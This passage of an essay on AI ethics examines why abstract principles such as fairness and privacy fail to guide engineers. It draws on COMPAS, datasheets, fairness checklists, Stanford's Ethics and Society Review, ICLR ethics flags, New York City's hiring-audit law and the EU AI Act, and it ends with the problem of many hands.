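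The base rates are open to dispute too. Courts and police record only the offences they learn about. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Malone-Gawu (2025) notes in *Beyond the Algorithm* that crime-prediction programs trained on past arrests can reproduce decades of disproportionate policing. An engineer could equalise the chosen measure on the recorded data and still build an unfair program.

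Defenders of ethical principles reasonably argue that a principle should leave "fairness" open because no single measure suits courts, hospitals and employers alike. Guidelines can instead require developers to choose a measure, test the system against it and publish the choice. This would have improved the argument over COMPAS by letting critics challenge Northpointe's preferred measure before courts relied on the scores, although it would not have settled which measure Northpointe should choose.

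### Agreement on words

Two people could both sign a declaration that AI should be fair and still disagree about which measure to use, even if they understand the mathematics equally well. Someone who thinks a court's first duty is to avoid punishing people for crimes they would not commit will probably want equal false positive rates, while someone who thinks a given score should mean the same thing for every defendant will want equal predictive values.

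Mittelstadt describes fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for concepts that people can rationally and sincerely interpret in conflicting ways, depending on their political and philosophical beliefs. The more varied the organisations signing a common statement, he argues, the more abstract its wording has to be. Abstract wording can hide their disagreement, but it returns as soon as someone has to design a product. Developers then settle the disagreement as they see fit, although nobody chose them to decide a political question.

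In one of Munn's examples, the Montreal declaration calls for AI to promote the "well-being of all sentient creatures", but data centres that help people communicate and do business also produce carbon emissions that harm other animals. In another, a European statement on AI calls for sustainability, a goal the oil and gas industry also invokes when promoting its own use of AI. Munn adds that a company can define such terms to fit product features and business goals it has already chosen.

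However, people can disagree about a word's definition and still agree about most of the cases it covers. A hospital that accidentally published its patients' records would violate privacy under all three of the weather-app engineer's interpretations. A principle can rule out some designs without identifying the best of the rest. The objection from abstraction is stronger when an engineer has to choose between several defensible designs, as with COMPAS, than when a company does something almost everyone would condemn.

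Asking users gives developers limited help in settling the remaining disagreements. Carroll and colleagues ran a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to estimate how much they valued each of 11 principles in medical, financial and educational AI systems. Overall, participants gave most weight to privacy, fairness and transparency, and less to sustainability and solidarity. But their preferences varied considerably by country and by what the system was used for. The largest of the four groups the researchers identified, with 47% of participants, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility. Even a stable ranking would not show an engineer which error rate users want her to equalise, only that they care more about, say, fairness than sustainability.

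### What defenders expect of principles

Munn concludes that ethics principles are "useless", and even dangerous because they divert money and expertise from better approaches. His first reason is that the principles are too abstract. He also argues that the technology industry's culture works against ethics and that companies face no consequences for ignoring the principles.

Defenders reply that a principle is a starting point for writing more specific requirements and was never supposed to be an instruction. They also set a lower standard than Munn for putting a principle into practice. Munn expects people to work out the conflicts in the design of the product. The defenders require only that someone who is not an ethicist can tell whether a team has met a requirement. For example, a guideline could require a company to tell users about a system's limitations in clear language and leave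 the wording and layout to the designers.

This answers the charge that principles are meaningless, but their value then depends on whether anyone does the remaining work. Few of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues surveyed offered practical tools. In the defenders' favour, most AI guidelines were only a few years old when Munn criticised them, and some later ones are much more detailed. Some include advice on balancing a system's accuracy against how well people can understand its decisions, with more weight on accuracy in healthcare and on explanation in policing.

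A second defence is that principles give professionals a shared vocabulary and, over time, a different culture. "Do no harm" doesn't settle whether a doctor may help a patient to die, yet medical schools keep teaching it. The principle of respect for autonomy helped displace the attitude that "doctor knows best". A doctor who has absorbed it will check that a patient understands an operation, not just collect a signature. Developers who often discuss inclusion and explanation may also design differently from those who discuss only speed and efficiency. Detailed rules can't anticipate every decision, so people's attitudes matter too.

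The defence is plausible, but it is a claim about behaviour and needs evidence. Attitudes in medicine changed alongside laws, research scandals and new training, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the principles. The studies of company codes give the idea some support, since codes appeared to influence what people judged to be right more than what they did. Munn describes a less encouraging result from interviews that Vakkuri and colleagues carried out with AI developers at five companies. The participants already had at least some of the vocabulary, and all of them said ethics was important, but when asked whether their development practices took it into account, they all answered no.

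Munn's claim that principles take resources from better work is also weak. He gives no figures for what organisations spend on them, and some of his alternatives could equally be ways of carrying out principles. For example, he recommends audits and standard documents that describe datasets and models, which a company committed to transparency would have an obvious reason to adopt. Despite the title of his article, Munn and his opponents largely agree that engineers need more specific tools. Whether those tools help is an empirical question.

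### Datasheets and what engineers notice

A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and describes how its creators collected it, what its limitations are and which uses they recommend. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They observed that a model is unlikely to work well if its training data don't match the situation where people will use it, and that machine learning had no standard process for documenting data. An engineer who downloads a collection of faces may not know who the people are or whether they agreed to be included.

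In her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether datasheets make engineers more likely to notice ethical issues. She gave machine learning engineers an unfamiliar set of training data and a facial recognition task, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also had a datasheet explaining why and how the data were collected, what they contained, and how to use and maintain them. Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one.

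Boyd divides ethical sensitivity into recognising an issue, working out its details and judging what to do. The engineers relied heavily on the datasheets both to recognise issues and to work out their details. This makes sense because a datasheet provides facts about the data that no principle could contain. An engineer who values consent can't apply that value to a photograph until she knows how it was obtained.

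In the earlier experiment, McNamara and colleagues found that reading the ACM code made no detectable difference, but they gave developers a ready-made dilemma, whereas Boyd's engineers had to discover the problem themselves. Boyd's experiment also compared a datasheet with no datasheet, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the datasheet's ethical content and how much from having more information. People who have to voice their thoughts to a researcher may also reflect more than they would alone at work.

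An engineer who learns from a datasheet that people did not consent to the use of their photographs still has to decide whether to reject the dataset, and may need her manager's permission to do so. Boyd recognised that engineers need help after they notice a problem. In another part of the dissertation, she designed a digital guide for understanding an ethical concern in detail and finding technical tools to address it.

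### Checklists and who writes them

A checklist goes further than a datasheet because it prompts a team to act at particular points in a project. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) found that few existing AI ethics checklists appeared to have been designed with practitioners. Most consisted of yes-or-no questions, which can make a difficult choice look like a matter of compliance.

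Other industries had already learned how such checklists can fail. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers studied how pilots used their pre-flight checklists. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several items together, and so missed critical actions. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better model for AI ethics, because structural engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed risks, many of which nobody can list in advance.

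The researchers therefore designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who were working on 37 products, services or consulting projects. They first held 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and other colleagues drafted a checklist with six stages, from imagining a system to updating it after launch, and six to fourteen items in each. In 27 workshops, 38 people then suggested changes. In the first round of workshops, they put coloured dots on the items their teams would find particularly easy or difficult. In the second, the researchers showed them storyboards of how a company might use the checklist.

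Practitioners described work on fairness as improvised and dependent on a few passionate individuals. They thought a checklist could make this work a regular process and strengthen the position of people who raised concerns, but only if it fitted their team's existing work and the organisation supported it. Interviews and workshops are a good way to find out what practitioners want, but they can't show whether a team that uses the checklist builds a fairer product.

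The checklist also doesn't remove the need to interpret fairness. One item in the draft is "Define fairness criteria", and a team working on a program like COMPAS would still have to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive values. But the team would know it had a choice to make and could discuss it before launch. The published version, Madaio, Stark and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist*, adds that people belong to overlapping groups, so checking race and gender separately can hide harm to, say, older Black women. This advice is useful, but it multiplies the comparisons a team has to make and the possible conflicts.

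The more specific a checklist is, the fewer systems it suits. One written for a medical scanner will be little use to a team building a chatbot, and one that covers both will be vague about each. Madaio, Chen and colleagues report in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose tools can lack the relevance or detail that practitioners need. Someone in each team then has to adapt the tool, which takes time and expertise. For her 2025 dissertation, Malone-Gawu interviewed nine practitioners involved in building and governing AI, who described organisational pressure to put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. Nine interviews can't show how common this pressure is, but they suggest why a team might tick the boxes on a general checklist without adapting it.

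### When committed people see different problems

Datasheets and checklists assume that people in different organisations will recognise roughly the same ethical problems once they have the right information. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question this assumption, arguing that people's profession and employer influence what they regard as an ethical problem. In their account, people work out what a principle means as they deal with particular data, users and technical problems. They reject the usual view that principles come first and engineers then succeed or fail in applying them.

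Do-Ngoc and Carmel studied AI systems for combating human trafficking because the people who build them usually share a serious moral purpose, which makes any failure harder to blame on the pursuit of profit than it would be at an ordinary technology company. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people, including developers, researchers, police officers, civil society workers and people in commercial firms. They found six through professional connections, five through other interviewees and three through their own searches.

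Participants differed most clearly over privacy. One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for possible victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be watching the screen and worried that traceable data would expose victims, so the chatbot doesn't require accounts or collect IP addresses, and it has a button for leaving quickly. Another participant, who investigated trafficking on the dark web, gathered and combined as much data as possible to find victims. This investigator cared about data protection law as far as it concerned keeping that data secure, but called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause".

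Both could sincerely endorse principles of privacy and preventing harm. A more precise definition of privacy might not bring them closer to agreement, because they disagree about which harm is worse. Not everyone who worked with the police shared the investigator's view. One participant who built tools for police and border agencies saw the benefits of linking personal data but thought that identifying individuals was much riskier, and considered the resulting limits on investigations "completely justified for human rights".

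The interviews also describe technical decisions that were ethical decisions. A researcher who worked with victims' records warned that a change in the number of recorded cases reflected how many people had received help, not how many had been exploited. Anyone who trained a model on those records as a measure of trafficking would build that confusion into the model. Another team considered adding photographs to a screening tool for workers, to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff supported the idea, but the developers left the photographs out because they judged the risk to workers too great.

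Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which an ethical concern can fail to take effect. People may not notice it, as when an investigator had little to say about whether the use of demographic data could lead to racial profiling. They may notice it but give it less weight than something else. A participant who worked on software for assessing suppliers said, "we still need to drive revenue first". They may consider it important but lack the money or authority to act, or pass the responsibility to whoever uses the technology. Finally, a team may build a safeguard that nobody deploys or maintains.

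This account is more useful than one that describes only a gap between principles and practice, because each kind of loss calls for a different remedy. Ethics training might help someone who has not noticed a problem, but not someone who has no budget to solve it. The evidence is limited, however, because the researchers relied on interviews without watching anyone design a system, and they interviewed no trafficking survivors. The participants also differed in their jobs, technologies and personal histories as well as their institutions, so 14 interviews can't establish which of these led them to see privacy differently.

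The study also does not eliminate the gap completely. One participant was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, and concluded that doing so responsibly would require long contact with the people who would use it. The fellowship that funded the work provided neither the money nor the connections for this, so the participant could not do what the principle required, and the prototype remained unfinished. By contrast, a member of the team that rejected the photographs credited the team's fieldwork and revisions to the "luxury of time" at a research institute.

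Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend that developers record their assumptions, the trade-offs they made and the alternatives they rejected. Ordinary documentation lacks such a record. A datasheet describes the data that a team collected, so it would not show that the developers had considered and rejected photographs. A successor who faced the same problem of similar names might then add photographs without knowing why they had been left out.

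## What happens when nobody enforces a principle

Suppose the weather company settles what privacy means by requiring teams to delete location data after 24 hours. A team that wants to improve its forecasts could still keep the data for a year, and if nobody checked the database, the team would lose nothing by doing so.

### What enforcement requires

For the rule to have force, the company has to owe the duty to someone, here its users, who then have grounds to complain. The rule must also set a standard that another person can check, as the 24-hour limit does. Someone outside the team needs access to the database, and a team that keeps the data must face a penalty. The people who decide the penalty must be independent of the team and its managers, who may want the data themselves.

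If one of these parts is missing, strengthening the others may achieve little. A million-dollar fine won't deter a team if nobody can inspect its database. Independence is especially hard for a company to provide because the executives who write an internal rule can also change it, as some AI companies have done with their public pledges.

### Four differences between medicine and AI development

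Many AI guidelines have settled on principles resembling those of medical ethics, which asks doctors to respect patients' autonomy, do good, avoid harm and treat people justly. But Mittelstadt identifies four features of medicine that give doctors reason to follow their principles and that AI development lacks.

Medicine has a common aim, since doctors and patients both want the patient to get better even when they disagree about treatment. Doctors also have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. A company that sells a risk score to a court has the court as its customer and owes its main fiduciary duty to its shareholders, so the defendant's interests have to compete with those of the court and the shareholders. Hospitals also have budgets to meet, but Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation limits how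 far they can sacrifice patients' interests to save money.

Medicine also has a long professional history, and scandals led it to adopt stricter standards. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set out principles for research on human beings after Nazi doctors had experimented on prisoners. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines with different norms. Surgeons usually find out when an operation goes wrong, but AI developers may never learn how their decisions affected people. An engineer who sets the cutoff in a hiring program, for example, is unlikely to meet the applicants it rejects.

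Mittelstadt's third difference, the lack of proven methods for turning principles into practice, affects enforcement as well as design. A disciplinary board can't easily find a developer negligent if the profession has no accepted standard of careful work.

The last difference Mittelstadt describes between medicine and software development is accountability. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence and livelihood. Software developers in most countries need no licence. Mittelstadt finds it odd that governments license people in high-risk professions but not the developers of systems that replace those people's judgement. He suggests licensing developers of high-risk systems first, such as facial recognition for the police.

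### How well licences work

Medicine's safeguards have sometimes failed badly. In the Tuskegee study, doctors at the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated so they could observe the disease. The study began in 1932, and professional standards did not stop it. It ended only after a press report in 1972.

Ordinary misconduct can also escape discipline. When Catherine DesRoches and colleagues surveyed US doctors for a 2010 article in JAMA, 17% said they had direct knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague, and about a third of those doctors had not reported the colleague. In 2011 the campaign group Public Citizen found that state medical boards had taken no action against 55% of 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their right to practise there.

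These figures show gaps in detection and punishment, but not how many doctors behave well because they fear losing their licences. Some of the hospitals' decisions may also have concerned conduct that did not justify action by a state board. Licensing probably deters some misconduct, since a doctor has so much to lose, but licences alone would not make AI developers as accountable as Mittelstadt's comparison might suggest.

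Engineering licences work best when one person takes responsibility for a design. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. Missouri later took away the licences of two engineers at the firm responsible for the structural design. An engineer signs and seals the drawings for a building, so investigators knew whom to hold responsible.

Many US states exempt engineers from licensing if they design products for the manufacturer that employs them, and most software developers at technology companies similarly don't need a license. Developers have also shown little interest in becoming licensed. The council that prepares US engineering exams introduced one for software in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

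### What the ACM can do to a member

Anderson, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Using the New ACM Code of Ethics in Decision Making* that professional associations once saw a code combined with an ethics review board as a way to deter misconduct and convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves.

The ACM does have a disciplinary procedure. Under the version that the ACM published in 2022, a complainant normally has 180 days after an alleged violation to report it. The chair of the ethics committee decides whether to pursue the complaint, and investigators may interview the people involved and read any documents they provide. If the chair finds a violation, the possible consequences include:

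- a letter of admonishment, counselling or community service;
- a ban on attending conferences, volunteering for the ACM or publishing with it;
- suspension or expulsion.

A member who rejects the chair's recommendation can have a hearing before the ACM's Council, which can impose a penalty only if at least three quarters of all its members agree. The chair may instead offer a hearing before three Council members, two of whom must agree.

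This procedure gives the accused a fair hearing before people her employer does not control. But the ACM is a private society and cannot make a company hand over its code or emails. The 180-day limit also suits complaints about harassment or plagiarism better than complaints about a flawed algorithm, whose effects may take years to appear, although the chair can accept late complaints.

The penalties matter most to academics. A ban on publishing with the ACM could seriously damage a computer scientist's career, since the society runs many of the field's main conferences, but it might make no difference to a developer at a weather company. Mittelstadt points out that expulsion wouldn't stop her working either, because she doesn't need to be a member to do her job.

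Publicity could make the penalty more serious, but the ACM keeps its disciplinary proceedings largely confidential. A draft policy described in Communications of the ACM would have released more information about people who violate the society's rules than the ACM or other professional societies did at the time.

### A worked example of deterrence

The size of a penalty affects whether it deters people. Suppose breaking a principle would earn an engineer 20,000, with a 5% chance of being caught. If the only penalty were losing a membership worth 200, the expected cost would be 0.05 × 200 = 10. If the penalty were losing a licence worth 1,000,000 in future income, the expected cost would be 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000. An engineer who cared only about money would break the principle in the first case and follow it in the second.

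In general, a violation pays when the gain is greater than the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size.

| Penalty | Size of the loss | Expected cost at 5% detection | Detection rate at which the cost equals the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of membership | 200 | 10 | None: even certain detection costs only 200 |
| Loss of licence | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2% |

Detection does not always lead to a penalty. If a board took away licences in only 45% of the cases it learned about, the expected cost of breaking the principle would fall from 50,000 to 22,500, slightly more than the gain. At 40%, it would equal the gain. A vague principle makes a penalty even less likely, because a board may know all the facts and still be unable to decide whether anyone broke it.

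The example also assumes that the same person receives the gain and bears the penalty. In practice, the company may earn the money while the engineer risks her licence. A large enough fine on the company would then be a better deterrent.

Most people do not decide how to act by this calculation alone, and many would follow the principle without any penalty. The studies of company codes also left it unclear how much enforcement adds. Cases where universities, conferences and governments attached consequences to ethical principles for AI may help show how much it does.

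### Stanford's condition for research money

Researchers who win a grant from Stanford University's AI institute cannot receive the money until they complete the Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues created the review, described in *ESR* (2021), to fill a gap left by the institutional review boards at most US universities. These boards protect people who take part in research but generally don't consider harm to society, so a project to build a surveillance algorithm might not need their approval if it did not study people directly.

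Applicants first describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They then state principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The reviewers can approve it, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend that the institute not fund it, but the institute makes the final decision.

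In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 smaller ones, three of which went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41.

One of the large projects proposed AI tutors for schools. The reviewers worried that schools might replace teachers with the tutors. They also pointed out that a program rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those least likely to drop out, and so neglect poorer students. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups, and consult experts in educational equity.

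The reviewers got a weaker commitment from a project to detect stress at work. They asked how the researchers would prevent employers from using the technology for surveillance, and the researchers mainly explained how they would protect their data. After further discussion, the researchers promised to describe the system's privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. This might influence other developers, but it would not stop an employer from building a version without those features.

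The researchers leading 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. Of those the panel had asked to respond to its concerns, 67% said so. Every respondent was willing to go through the process again.

This is encouraging, since withholding money can get researchers to reconsider a design while it is still easy to change. But Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group, so they did not know what the researchers would have done without the review. A few participants had applied to the programme because it included the review. The survey also recorded what researchers said about their designs but did not check whether they later kept their commitments. Still, Stanford had run the review for five years by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024).

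### Ethics statements and flags at AI conferences

AI conferences have a different kind of leverage because researchers want to publish there. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors for a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harms.

Authors have a reason to write such statements cautiously, since a detailed account of possible harms might count against them. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues note a similar problem with research funders in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Funders often ask applicants about the impact of their work but word the question in terms of benefits to society, which gives applicants little incentive to discuss risks.

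*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, under which its organisers accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so a penalty was possible but very rare.

Nishi and colleagues then investigated whether ethical criticism still affects a paper after a conference's decision. They studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. The researchers found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these 1,857 papers to later public versions and compared the versions to see whether the authors had dealt with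 the concern.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change in wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| A change in methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Substantial changes included removing details that identified people, obtaining consent, adding safety tests and restricting access to data. In the other 83% of cases, authors left the research itself unchanged.

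The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left some of those changes out of the next version. After a rejection, the original reviewers had no further influence, and the next conference's reviewers might not notice the same problem, since usually only one of the three to five original reviewers had raised it.

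The 17% figure is an imprecise measure of the flags' effect. Some authors might have made the same changes anyway. Others may have abandoned a project because of a flag, and Nishi and colleagues would have missed them because they looked only at papers that reappeared. The sample also leaves out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have had to satisfy the reviewers before publication. Some concerns may have required only a clearer explanation, so a change in wording would have been enough.

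Even so, the broken promises are good evidence that some authors respond more to the reviewers' leverage than to their arguments. Only three of the 25 invited authors agreed to an interview, but their comments fit this explanation. One called peer review "really about an editorial process". Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences review ethical questions before researchers collect their data, as Stanford's review already does.

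### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

A legal duty can fail for many of the same reasons as a voluntary principle. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have the tools independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates. Violators can be fined $500 to $1,500 a day.

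Auditors have to calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

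Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for evidence of compliance. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). These numbers were surprisingly low, since surveys suggested that automated hiring tools were already common.

But a missing report does not prove an employer broke the law. Some of the 391 employers may not have used such a tool, and others may have sent notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software and have different obligations, depending on how much weight they said they gave its scores. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning outsiders can't tell whether an employer that has published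 nothing is breaking the law.

This uncertainty weakened enforcement, which depended on complaints. A rejected applicant can't see how much weight the employer gave to a score, so she can't know whether she has grounds to complain. She also can't sue the employer under this law. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city when they published their findings.

An employer may even have a financial reason to stay silent. At $1,500 a day, one violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, and the expected cost is much lower if nobody complains. Publishing a poor result could help applicants bring a discrimination case under other laws, which might cost the employer far more. In the terms of the deterrence example, the law may increase the gain from staying silent while leaving the chance of a penalty close to zero.

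Auditors may also be unable to examine the software's inner workings or training data, because most employers rent it from another company and don't necessarily have that access themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies used software to track job applicants, although the law would not cover all of that software.

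The published audits could also be misleading because many applicants had not stated their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often push a tool's ratio below 0.8.

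In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring algorithms, 75% never reached the department responsible.

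The department did not use its own workbook for investigating violations or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, demonstrations of hiring tools and better handling of complaints. These changes could help with reported violations, but the law would still set no minimum ratio and employers would still decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

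### Which duties of the EU AI Act apply

The European Union's AI Act provides for much stronger penalties and powers of investigation. It also puts most duties on companies, which avoids fining an engineer for a decision that profits her employer. But in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the duties most relevant to engineers' everyday decisions.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
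|---|---|
| Not to use banned practices, such as harmful manipulation or unfair social scoring | Applies since February 2025 |
| Not to offer or use AI for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| To tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to label deepfakes | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| To add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | Applies since August to new systems, and since 2 December to older ones |
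| To document general-purpose models, respect copyright and summarise training data | Applies, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| To meet requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| To meet requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Companies that offer the most advanced ones must also address large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and order changes. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can fine these companies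 up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million.

According to the amending regulation, the delay occurred because the technical standards that tell companies how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems were not ready in time, and neither were the national bodies that check compliance. The difficulty of putting a principle into precise terms therefore helped delay enforcement even after legislators had agreed on penalties.

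The postponement also creates a loophole. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements for high-risk uses will cover a system already on the market only if its provider substantially modifies it after the new deadline. A company could release a hiring program in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

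It is too early to judge whether the penalties work, since the AI Office has had its powers over general-purpose models for only four months. The Office may be too small to use those powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030. National authorities, which enforce the rules for most other systems, also need money and staff.

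The United States has also intervened against an AI company, but not to enforce ethics principles. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to protect national security, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in an October article on the government's new "de facto" licensing system. The case shows that a government with the legal power can stop the release of a model quickly, but not that any government would use that power over a matter such as fairness or privacy.

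### Minimal compliance and the value of voluntary norms

Some people object that enforcement teaches companies and researchers to do the minimum. Medical research offers some support for this. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, who treat it as a hurdle to clear before starting work. Bernstein and colleagues likewise warn that internal compliance departments can come to exist mainly for show.

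The objection is persuasive when meeting the minimum does little to prevent the harm. An employer can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing evidence that its tool probably discriminates, and then keep using the tool. But a team that deletes location data after 24 hours only to avoid a fine protects its users just as well as a team that does so because it cares about privacy. Minimal compliance is a problem mainly when legislators or reviewers have chosen the wrong minimum or cannot write down what they want.

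People who enforce a rule can also require more when others find ways around it. In early versions of Stanford's review, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers then required them to describe what they would do about it. Dawson and colleagues recommend reviewing research both before it starts and after it finishes, so that researchers would have to account for what they actually did.

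No set of rules covers every harm, so it makes sense to combine enforcement with training and discussion rather than rely on goodwill alone.

Defenders of voluntary principles add that these often prepare the way for binding rules. In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on human beings: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The government later turned them into detailed regulations, known as the Common Rule, which institutional review boards apply. A legislature may find it harder to write such rules without agreed principles to start from.

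Voluntary and binding rules can also operate together. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The underlying duties apply to organisations whether or not they sign, but signing gives them a documented way to show compliance, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the amended AI Act, if a company under investigation by the AI Office offers to change its conduct, the Office can make the offer legally binding and fine the company for breaking it.

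Voluntary principles may also delay regulation. Mittelstadt warns that companies that publish principles and promise to regulate themselves give policymakers a reason not to pass new laws. The Belmont Report's principles did lead to binding rules, but partly because legislators had already decided to regulate. Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974, after the Tuskegee scandal, and that law created the commission that wrote the report.

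## Why addressing the individual engineer misses much of the harm

Hundreds of people at several companies may have worked on a hiring program or a chatbot, and nobody puts a professional seal on its design. Investigators of the Kansas City walkway collapse, by contrast, could start with the engineers who had sealed the drawings.

### Many hands and structural harm

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands". He was writing about governments, where one official drafts a policy, another finds the money and a third keeps quiet about its flaws, so citizens struggle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

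The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software contributed, but so did the manufacturer's decision to drop mechanical safety locks and its slow response to the first accidents. She added that programmers tend to regard bugs as inevitable, and that companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for it.

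AI has made the problem larger. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which nobody can be held to account for harm from AI. In one, responsibility is divided among roles, teams and levels of management within a company; in another, among the companies that supply, adapt and use a system.

When many people contribute to a harm, someone may have acted wrongly but be hard to identify. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young described how harm can also occur without anyone acting wrongly. She imagined Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. Flats near her job are too expensive, so she looks further out and spends her savings on a car to get to work. She finds a flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Everyone has treated her lawfully and even politely, yet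 she and her children may become homeless. Young called this structural injustice, and harm from technology can arise in the same way.

Suppose an engineer writes a program that helps landlords screen tenants by their savings. She could protect applicants' data, test the program carefully and describe it honestly. An applicant rejected for having too little savings could apply elsewhere if only one landlord used the program, but would have nowhere to go if every landlord in the city did. That harm would not come from a fault in the engineer's code.

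### Ladd's objection to professional codes

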